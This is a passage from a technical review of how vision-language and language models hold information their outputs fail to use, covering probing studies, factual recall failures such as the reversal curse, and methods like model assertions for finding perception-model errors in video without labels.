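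In a balanced set, the background agrees with the label half the time, so its average change is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) × 1 = 0, while the bird's is still 0.10. A new last layer trained on this set therefore learns to rely on the bird.

Refitting the last layer does less to correct ImageNet classifiers' tendency to rely on an object's texture more than its shape. On pictures where the two conflict, ResNet50 went by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%, so most of that increase required different features.

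### A much longer readout

In a vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. A small component called a projector converts these lists into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model uses them and the question to write the answer. The readout is an entire language model instead of one layer.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of such models with what a simple procedure could read directly from their encoders, using six tasks that need no outside knowledge. In the three matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and the other has four candidates. The procedure compares the patches' lists of numbers and picks the candidate most similar to the marked point. This requires no training, although the depth task did require a trained component. These are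 the percentages for one encoder, DINOv2, paired with the language model Vicuna.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two pictures of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match the same part of two different objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function, such as handles | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
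| Say which of two pictures shares a third's style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the picture that shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the matching tasks, so the whole model did worse than chance. It favoured some letters over others, and its answers followed much the same pattern when it was given a blank picture. Three other encoders and three widely used models of the time showed similar drops.

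To find where the model lost the information, Fu and colleagues then applied the direct procedure at later points in the model. It still worked after the projector and through most of the language model, though its performance sometimes declined sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports an earlier loss on a different task, outlining objects, where the information built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. Fu and colleagues also tried to improve the prompts by training up to ten artificial prompt tokens for each task, but accuracy barely changed.

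Finally, they retrained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable parameters. Retraining the language model helped most on most tasks. It also reduced the preference for certain letters. On the same-scene task, the total variation distance between the letter frequencies in the model's answers and those in the correct answers (half the sum of the absolute differences) fell from 0.494 to 0.121.

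These tests are fairly convincing evidence that the loss occurs in the language model, but the loss is smaller than the difference between 81.9% and 17.0%. The direct procedure receives the coordinates of the marked points, whereas the whole model has to find the marks, match them with their letters and then compare the patches, and it could fail at any of these steps. Retraining on 5,000 examples may also have taught the model a comparison it could not make before.

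### Telling flowers apart and naming them

The gap also appears when the model only has to name what a picture shows. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA1.5-7B, a vision-language model whose encoder comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP chose the right class from ImageNet's 1,000 74.8% of the time. LLaVA gave the right name 22.8% of the time when asked what was in the picture. Its accuracy rose to 47.6% when the researchers scored every class name and corrected for names the language model favours without a picture. A linear probe on the language model's last layer reached 77.1%.

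The gap was wider for 102 kinds of flower. LLaVA named 5.9% of the pictures correctly, or 26.8% with the scoring method, while the probe named 96.2%. But the probe learned the names from labelled pictures of the same kinds of flower. Its score shows that LLaVA's features distinguish the species, but LLaVA may never have learned which name goes with which flower. CLIP connects pictures with names through a separate text encoder, which LLaVA leaves out.

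Zhang and colleagues' results on training data support this explanation. They found that LLaVA did much better on classes that appeared often in its training. When they trained it to name ImageNet classes and adjusted only the projector, it reached 85.7%, slightly above the 85.2% of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. Adjusting the projector was enough here, perhaps because naming needs only a better link between features and words. It was not enough for Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, which require the language model to compare patches with one another.

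Misnaming a flower is therefore a doubtful example of an unknown known. The model had the information to tell the flower from others, but it may have lacked the name.

### Attention on the right place

In a language model, attention weights determine how much each token, including each image patch, contributes to the next step of the computation. Researchers can examine these weights to see which parts of a picture the model uses when it answers.

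In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers gave more attention to patches in that region than to other patches, even when the models answered wrongly. In one example, a model's answer included a "nano receiver" that the picture did not support. Liu and colleagues suggest that the phrase appeared with the brand name Logitech so often in training that the association overrode the picture.

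They then used the model's own attention to improve its answers:

1. They used about 100 marked pictures to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the marked regions.
2. For each new picture, they averaged the attention of those layers into a map, removed isolated specks and smoothed the rest.
3. They darkened the parts of the picture with little attention, by up to half, and asked the question again.

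They tested this on eight models with four sets of questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, and compared it with other methods that need no training. The table gives the average gain in exactly correct answers, in percentage points.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to look at the evidence | 0.1 |
| Darkening by the last layer's attention alone | 2.2 |
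| Having the model describe the picture before answering | 3.6 |
| Masking irrelevant regions and combining answers from both pictures | 4.4 |
| Darkening by the chosen layers' attention | 5.7 |

Darkening a picture adds no information about the answer, so the original pictures contained enough information to answer the questions that darkening fixed. However, the largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is poor evidence about that model, because Liu and colleagues took the attention maps for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models from Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL may have found information in the pictures that those models could not find themselves. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models used their own maps and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which removed about a tenth to a fifth of their errors.

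The other errors are harder to interpret. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt because that line looks like a total, and still misread the digits. So a model that attends to the evidence has found the right place, but may not have extracted the answer from it.

Pictures that contradict common knowledge are a clearer case. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count things in edited pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered detail, and probes could recover the relevant information from image encoders, but the answers still tended to follow what is normally true. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, and many models still gave the original answer. That result alone does not show where the fault lies, because the paper lists memorised answers, low resolution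 and tangled visual features among the likely causes.

### When the features are missing

Using the features better helps only if the features are good enough. In Fu and colleagues' table, the direct procedure failed on 18.1% of the same-scene points but 58.9% of the handles and other functional parts. Improving the language model could therefore fix most errors on the same-scene task, while many errors about function may come from the encoder.

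That inference has limits, because a language model can do more than compare lists of numbers. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

*Black Swan* (2024) offers evidence that vision-language models miss things in video. The model sees the beginning and end of a clip of an accident or prank and chooses one of three accounts of what happened in between. On 150 of these questions, LLaVA-Video scored 58.6%. Its score rose to 65.0% with captions written by people, and to 68.6% when people also described what had changed between the beginning and the end.

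The gains suggest that the model had failed to extract some of what the captions described. But they come from one model and amount to about ten more correct answers, then another five. A caption also puts information into words, the form a language model handles best, so it could help even if the model already had that information in its visual features. A probe on those features could test whether the information was there. Even with both kinds of help, the model got almost a third of the questions wrong, while a human expert scored 90% without any help.

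Optical illusions that hide one picture inside another are more direct evidence of a problem in perception. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models missed the hidden content at full size but recognised it in a shrunken copy. As with darkening, the original pixels must have contained enough information to recognise it. The paper attributes the failure to background detail, which dominates the features at full size and masks the hidden shape. If so, the model had the information in its input but not in a usable form, and a better readout of the same features might not have helped.

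### Does the gap persist in newer models?

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) makes a fairer comparison than Fu and colleagues did, by giving the probe only what the model has when it answers. It uses matching tasks to test six open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The probe reads the activations at the position where the model produces its answer and is not given the locations of the marked points.

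In one task, the model sees a marked squiggle in one picture and must find its exact copy among four candidates in a second picture. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while the probe scored 64%. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters still left a gap of 21 points. The same kind of probe found almost no gap on photographs, so what the probe itself learned probably does not explain the result. The model had compared the squiggles to some extent, but its answers often did not reflect the comparison.

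It is less clear that the answer ever depended on this signal. Zhang removed it in one test and strengthened it up to fourfold in another, and neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. This information therefore ranks only as decodable on the scale of evidence for possession.

Qwen3-VL-8B failed for a different reason when matching the same part of two different objects. It scored 43.8% and the probe at the answer position scored 43.3%, so that position held no information that the output had failed to use. Yet a probe given the relevant locations in the two pictures scored 16 points higher than the one at the answer position. The image tokens contained useful information about the match, but the language model compared them only weakly and did not carry the result forward.

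Zhang then trained about 0.02% of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, all in 32 attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) that link the two pictures. After 2,000 examples, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training random heads in the same layers instead raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. Accuracy on same-scene matching, which the training did not include, also rose, from 78.2% to 93.4%. This suggests that the model learned a general way to compare features it already had, which it may not have been able to do before training.

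Two other studies also place much of the problem after the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that a regression could recover the slant of a textured surface from the tokens that enter the language model, but the model's answers did not vary smoothly with the slant. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do best when the target has a name. Zhang found that names improved both the answers and the probe, but the gap between answers and probe was almost the same for nameable shapes as for squiggles.

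The classifier that relies on the background is the strongest case for a readout failure, because new weights on the same features correct it. The failure on exact copies also seems to be in the readout, though strengthening the signal has not fixed it. In matching parts of different objects, the model fails at the comparison, between the features and the readout. With hidden pictures, the failure is probably in the features themselves.

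The gap on exact copies depends on model size. Within the Qwen3-VL family, it grew between the models with 2 and 4 billion parameters and shrank between those with 8 and 32 billion, and the largest model matched almost all the nameable shapes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) extends probing to the encoders of newer models, including Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma4 31B. It warns that a low score may reflect its method, which averages the features over the picture, rather than missing information. These studies examined the activations of open models only. Outsiders cannot run the same probes on the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether those still compute visual information that their answers ignore.

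## Why do language models fail to state facts they have stored?

When a language model answers a factual question without documents to consult, the information has to come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A wrong answer can mean that training never stored the fact, or that the fact was stored but the model failed to retrieve it. Only the second case is an unknown known. A model that lacks the fact needs more training data or a search engine, while a model that has it may need only a different prompt.

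### Separating ignorance from failed recall

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) by whether the model knew the answer. They collected six replies to each trivia question, one by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, and five by random sampling. If none of the six contained the right answer, they classed the error as ignorance. If all six did, they took the model to know the fact and asked again with a changed prompt, counting a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. They excluded questions with one to five correct replies.

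The models got 4% to 12% of their known facts wrong under the mildest change to the prompt, which was a request for factual and precise answers. Llama, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal and then the Arctic fox. This prompt also contained one worked example instead of three, so the request itself may not have caused the errors. The models got 11% to 24% of their known facts wrong under the harshest change, which put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt.

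Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. It fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. Some of that difference comes from how the questions were selected, because the first group contains only questions that the model had just answered correctly six times. Six failures are also weak evidence of ignorance. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its replies, six independent replies would all miss it about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

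### Ranking answers instead of producing them

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the extent to which the model ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones, so this definition does not depend on any single reply. Let A be the set of correct answers to a question q, W the set of wrong ones, and S a function that uses the model to score an answer.

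K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|), where a is in A and w is in W

K is 1 if a scorer gives every correct answer a higher score than every wrong one. An external scorer may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, while an internal scorer may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer's average K is higher than that of every external scorer by a statistically significant margin.

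One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. With two correct answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to rank.

| Scorer | What it measures | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (external) | How likely the model is to generate the answer | 3 of 8 |
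| Probability adjusted for length (external) | The same, averaged over the answer's tokens | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) (external) | How likely the model is to output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe (internal) | How likely a linear probe rates the answer to be correct, from the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on separate questions.

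The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question, on average 40% above the best external scorer. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external scorer, so the models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to generate.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the reference answer, yet the probe scored it above every wrong candidate. This share fell to 7.2% when counting only questions where the reference answer also had a probability below 1%.

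Luck probably explains little of this. The 9% is about a sixth of the questions on which every sample was wrong. A random ranking would put the right answer first that often only if there were about five different wrong answers, and 1,000 samples on a hard question should contain many more. The probe's training also made this result less likely, because its correct examples were mostly the model's own greedy answers, which would tend to teach the probe to favour answers the model is likely to generate.

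Still, the probe shows only that the fact is decodable, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer. Most of the possible improvement was therefore missed because sampling did not produce that answer.

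### A fact that works in one direction

One cause of failed recall is the order in which the training text states a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly what the training had contained. One set of facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", always put the name first, and each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A second set always put the description first. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model.

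| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the model had learned a fact with the name before the description, a question that gave the description made the correct name no more likely than a random name from the training data. Sampling more answers would therefore not have helped. Training on other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, did not help either.

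The likely explanation lies in how these models learn. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

log P(text) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

When a sentence starts with Barrington's name and gives the title later, the model is trained to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80%. The two models differ in other ways, but a new training method targeting the problem raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved results on reversed questions.

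If the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the model can answer either question, because attention can find the name or the title there and copy the other. The model can evidently reverse a statement, but it cannot get from the title to a name that is only in its weights.

The weights still contain the connection. Someone could recover it by asking the model what each person in the training data is known for and picking the one whose answer is *A Journey Through Time*. If the model answers correctly for that person but can't name them when given the title, the connection is an unknown known.

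Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had just named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, so this is weaker evidence about the cause.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty. When they were later hungry, they went straight to food they had previously ignored. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability. A network stores information in a form that suits its training task, and often cannot use it for a sufficiently different one.

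Their account predicts these results for a model that learned the Barrington fact name first:

| | Question asks for the title | Question asks for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | Correct | Correct |
| Sentence only in the training data | Correct | Wrong |

Transformers trained from scratch on invented relations showed this pattern, with accuracy near zero in the last cell. An experiment with secret codes gave even clearer evidence. Each codebook paired 40 input symbols with output symbols. The training data contained whole codebooks and messages encoded with them, but some codebooks had entries that were never used in a message. The model could recite these codebooks, including the unused entries. It could also encode with those entries when the codebook was in the prompt, but it almost always failed when the codebook was absent. Because the model could recite the entries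 it failed to use, this is one of the strongest cases of an unknown known in a language model.

Lampinen and colleagues then put a relevant training document in the prompt, among irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. This nearly solved the reversals and the codes. However, the researchers chose the relevant document, whereas a real search system would have to find it. The model also had to learn to use such documents from training examples that required it to apply one part of a text to another. Without those examples, accuracy was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codes. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped, but the model still did far worse than on goals it had been trained to reach.

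Even the model without retrieval handled reversals fairly well when similar entities shared many attributes, because it could infer the answer from the associations between them.

### Storage or recall?

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5, and four sizes of Gemma 3. Outsiders cannot inspect most of these models' weights, so the tests use only the models' replies to questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

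A model counts as having stored a fact if it can complete the original passage when it is cut off just before the answer, or answer a question placed after that passage. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. The model replies eight times per test and passes if more than half of the gradable replies are correct. Only the knowledge tests allow step-by-step reasoning, and they are also run without it.

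Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Storage was still a serious limit for the Gemma 3 models. The smallest had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%.

Rare facts were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least viewed fifth, it had stored 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled only 63.3% of those. Reversing the question reduced recall less than in the experiment with invented facts, perhaps because training text often states real facts both ways. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models.

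These percentages exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two storage tests, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge tests. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as stored and only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. Real results for the same fact are not independent, and taking a majority of eight replies removes much of the random variation, so many of the recall failures are probably genuine. A fairer comparison would use one test of each kind.

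The passage might also help a model guess a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, but they used a language model to identify them. A stronger control would run the same test on passages about events after the model's training ended, where the model could succeed only by guessing. With these reservations, recall seems to be the main limit for the leading models on facts from Wikipedia. The finding may not extend to obscure facts that aren't in any encyclopaedia.

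### What reasoning recovers

With reasoning, the Gemini and GPT-5 models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. This is surprising because each question is about a single fact and requires no chain of deductions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning improved recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and used Flash to find out why. They replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of 1,000 questions, Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with its own reasoning. Using the phrase only once helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation involved in processing more tokens. The benefit declined when the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

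The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Flash gave the wrong name without reasoning but answered correctly after listing the kings. The researchers extracted the facts from Flash's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave Flash the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

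Reasoning can also mislead a model when it contains false facts. On the same set of 1,000 questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions are likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

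By default, models may recall fewer facts than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning for factual recall unless prompted to think step by step.

### Did luck or the prompt supply the answer?

*Thinking to Recall* mostly counts a question as answered if any of up to 100 attempts is correct. With 100 attempts, a model that guesses at random among 50 plausible years would succeed about 87% of the time, so more varied guessing could explain some of the gains from reasoning. But reasoning also raised accuracy on single attempts. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning made the newer models' replies to the same question more consistently correct, which more varied guessing would not do.

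A prompt written by a person can contain the answer or a strong hint. The model's own reasoning is safer because the model generates it from only the question and its weights. But the model can still infer an answer it never stored, for example by combining other facts. Calderon and colleagues checked for this using facts that had failed the storage tests, and reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of them. Inference and guessing therefore seem to explain a minority of the recovered facts.

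Training can also help models state facts they have stored. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer without reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question they found to be about a fact in the training set, so the training should not have taught the models the tested facts. Accuracy on three sets of questions still rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On one of these sets, Llama improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. It scored only 29.5% after ordinary training on the correct answers to the same training questions, so the improvement did not come merely from learning what kind of answer to give.

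Yang and colleagues also looked at test questions in that set that the original models had not answered correctly in any of 128 samples. The retrained models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since training changes many answers and a few of the new ones will happen to be right. The method did not help on a fourth, harder set, where the models had started at about 4% to 5% accuracy. The models may never have stored those facts, or may have produced the right answers too rarely during training for the reward to have any effect.

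## How can such errors be found without labelled data?

If two outputs cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, and we can spot the conflict without knowing the right answer. Suppose a detector marks a pedestrian at the kerb in one video frame, reports nobody there in the next, and marks her again in the third. At thirty frames a second, she would have had to leave and return within a fifteenth of a second, so the detector probably made a mistake.

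The conflict doesn't show which output was wrong. The detector may have missed a real pedestrian in the second frame, or a bollard may have set off false alarms in the first and third. Only the miss could be an unknown known. It's also possible that a van briefly hid the pedestrian, in which case the detector made no mistake. Such checks therefore find only possible errors, and their value depends on how many of these are real and how many errors the checks miss.

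### Why uncertainty is a poor alarm

Engineers often look for errors where a model is least certain, which for a detector means boxes that score close to the threshold. This search misses pedestrians for whom the detector proposed no box, as well as errors with high scores, such as a box scored at 0.95 around a shadow.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, measured how high such errors can score. They ran the one-pass detector SSD on night-time street video and applied three simple checks to its output. They then took the ten highest-scoring errors caught by each check and ranked them by score among all of the detector's boxes. Some errors reached the 94th percentile.

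A missed object has no score of its own, so for flicker they used the average score of the boxes in the surrounding frames. This average measures the detector's confidence in the object just before and after the gap, not its confidence that the object was absent. It is still useful because a detector that scores an object highly on both sides of a gap can very likely recognise it.

### Model assertions

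Kang and colleagues call their checks model assertions. Each is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score. Zero means no suspected error, and a higher score means a more serious suspected error. Programmers have put similar checks into ordinary software since the 1940s.

Many of these checks have the same form, so the developer can specify them with three things:

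- Id(y), which gives each output y an identifier
- Attrs(y), which lists attributes that should stay the same for all outputs with that identifier
- T, a time limit in seconds, below which an object should not appear or disappear

The software then generates the checks. One tests whether attributes stay the same. For example, the hair colour a model assigns to a newsreader should not change within a scene. Another allows at most one change between present and absent in any window of T seconds. Suppose T is one second and the pedestrian has the identifier 7.

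| Frame | Time | Object 7 | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 s | Present | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 s | Absent | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 s | Present | 2 |

Two changes within a second trigger the flicker assertion. She would not have triggered it if she had walked off and not returned, because there would have been only one change, or if she had returned after three seconds, because the two changes would have been too far apart.

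The weak point is the identifier, which the software has to infer, whereas Tung and colleagues' consistency score uses identity numbers from annotators. The software gives each new box a number and reuses it for later boxes that seem to belong to the same object. If it gives the pedestrian in the third frame the number 8, the assertion treats object 7 as having left and object 8 as having arrived, and reports no flicker. If the software mistakes one person for another, the assertion may report a gap that never occurred.

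Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines of code. They then inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each to see whether the model's output was wrong.

| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 100% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm label switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
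| Flicker | An object disappears and returns too quickly | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only very briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The lidar and camera models disagree | 98% |

With a sample of only 50 alarms, about 6% of all alarms could be false even if every sampled alarm was correct, and a measured precision of 88% could mean a true precision between about 76% and 95%. All the false alarms for *flicker* and *appear* came from wrong identifiers, so better matching should reduce them.

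These figures don't show how many errors the assertions missed. Kang and colleagues measured that only for human labels. They bought labels from a commercial service for 1,000 random frames of the night video and found 32 wrong classes among 469 boxes. An assertion that an object should keep its class caught four of the 32. Because the frames were chosen at random, many objects probably appeared in only one, so there was no second label to compare. Even so, an assertion can be right nearly every time it flags an error and still miss most errors.

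#### Using the alarms for training

Assertions can help developers decide which frames people should label next. Kang and colleagues' method first samples frames at random from those that each assertion flagged. After each round of labelling and retraining, it measures how much less often each assertion fires. It then takes more frames from the assertions with the largest drops, favouring frames with high severity scores. It divides a quarter of its labelling budget evenly among the assertions so that it keeps sampling from all of them.

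On the night video, this method reached a mean average precision (mAP, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100) of 62 with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by uncertainty. Each run used only 500 labelled frames in total, so the saving was at most 200 frames, and each trial was run only twice.

The software can also generate labels. For a changed attribute, it proposes the most common value. For a gap, it uses a function supplied by the developer, which might average the positions of the boxes on either side. These labels are called weak because a rule produced them and no person checked them. Kang and colleagues trained SSD on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker assertion and 250 random ones. Without human labels, SSD's mAP on a different day's video rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Similar training raised the accuracy of the heart-rhythm model from 70.7% to 72.1%.

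SSD improved a lot, but filling the gaps may not explain all of the improvement. SSD had learned from still photographs, so almost any training on this street at night might have helped. A better comparison would train SSD on the same 1,000 frames with the detector's own boxes left uncorrected.

SSD also dates from 2016. More accurate detectors tend to flicker less, so the flicker assertion should fire less often on them. A larger share of its alarms could come from wrong identifiers.

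The assertion also needs closely spaced frames. Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, because its labelled frames come only twice a second. A car at 50 km/h moves about seven metres between frames, far enough to pass behind a lorry, and its boxes in the two frames may not overlap.

### Learning what looks normal

Hand-written rules catch only the kinds of error people thought of when writing them. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Fixy, a system that learns what is normal from existing labels. The user names quantities such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object, and Fixy estimates how likely each value is. For example, it would give a car speed of 300 mph a low likelihood.

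Fixy links the boxes that seem to belong to one object into a track and averages the logarithms of the likelihoods p:

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In one example, a truck has two box volumes with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and a speed with a likelihood of 0.21, which gives a score of −1.17. To look for a model's errors, Fixy replaces each likelihood p with 1 − p, so that unlikely tracks come first. The truck then scores −0.40. A track with three likelihoods of 0.05 would score −0.05 and rank above it.

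Fixy is claimed to be up to twice as precise as hand-written assertions at finding objects that human labellers missed. It looks for plausible tracks that a model produced where no human label exists. On public driving data from Lyft, 69% of its top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 32% for a hand-written assertion with its flags in random order and 39% with them sorted by the model's confidence. On the developers' own data, Fixy's advantage over the sorted flags was small, 76% against 71%. In one carefully checked 15-second scene, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects.

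In this task, the person missed an object that the model had found. Kang and colleagues found label errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes, so even a count of misses based on labelled data can be wrong.

They also used Fixy to find errors by a lidar model, after excluding those that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had found. Over five scenes, 82% of its top ten candidates were errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling. Some of these errors had confidence scores as high as 95%. Many belonged to tracks without a gap, so they could not have triggered a flicker assertion. In one such track, the boxes around a truck overlapped from frame to frame but changed in an unlikely way. These errors were wrong boxes and wrong classes rather than missing objects, so Fixy complements the flicker assertion more than it replaces it.

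### Deciding which frame is wrong

Neither system determines whether a gap is a missed detection or the boxes around it are false alarms. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a way to decide. Its method tracks each detection up to three frames forwards and backwards. If the tracked box matches a detection of the same class, the method links the two. If it matches nothing, the method records a candidate, a place where the detector may have missed an object.

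They then look for the set of labels L with the lowest total cost:

E(L) = Σ φ(l_v) + Σ ψ(l_v, l_w)

The first sum counts the boxes and gaps v whose labels differ from the detector's output. The second counts the linked pairs v and w in which only one is labelled as containing an object. For a pedestrian the detector reports as present, then absent, then present, the main possibilities are as follows.

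| Explanation | Cost of overruling the detector | Cost of disagreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector was right each time | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| She was there throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She was never there | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The simplest explanation is that the detector missed her in the second frame. If the detector instead reports someone only in the second frame, the simplest explanation is a false alarm. With only the first two frames, all three explanations are equally simple, so the conflict shows that something is wrong, but a third frame is needed to suggest which output is wrong.

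The method works like a vote, so it fails when the detector is usually wrong. If the detector finds the pedestrian in only the middle one of seven frames, treating the other six as misses carries a penalty of 6, while treating the one correct detection as a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. The method therefore chooses the second explanation and discards the only evidence that the detector could recognise her.

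Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues show pictures of the inferred errors, but measure their quality only by using them to choose frames for labelling. On real videos, labelling the 10% of frames chosen by the method gave an accuracy of 0.830, compared with 0.821 for random choice and 0.839 for labelling everything. On synthetic driving video, the method scored 0.599 and the best uncertainty measure 0.597. Choosing frames by their true number of false alarms reached only 0.607, so even perfect inference would have added little. These results measure the value of choosing frames more than the method's ability to tell misses from false alarms.

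### A flicker rule in temporal logic

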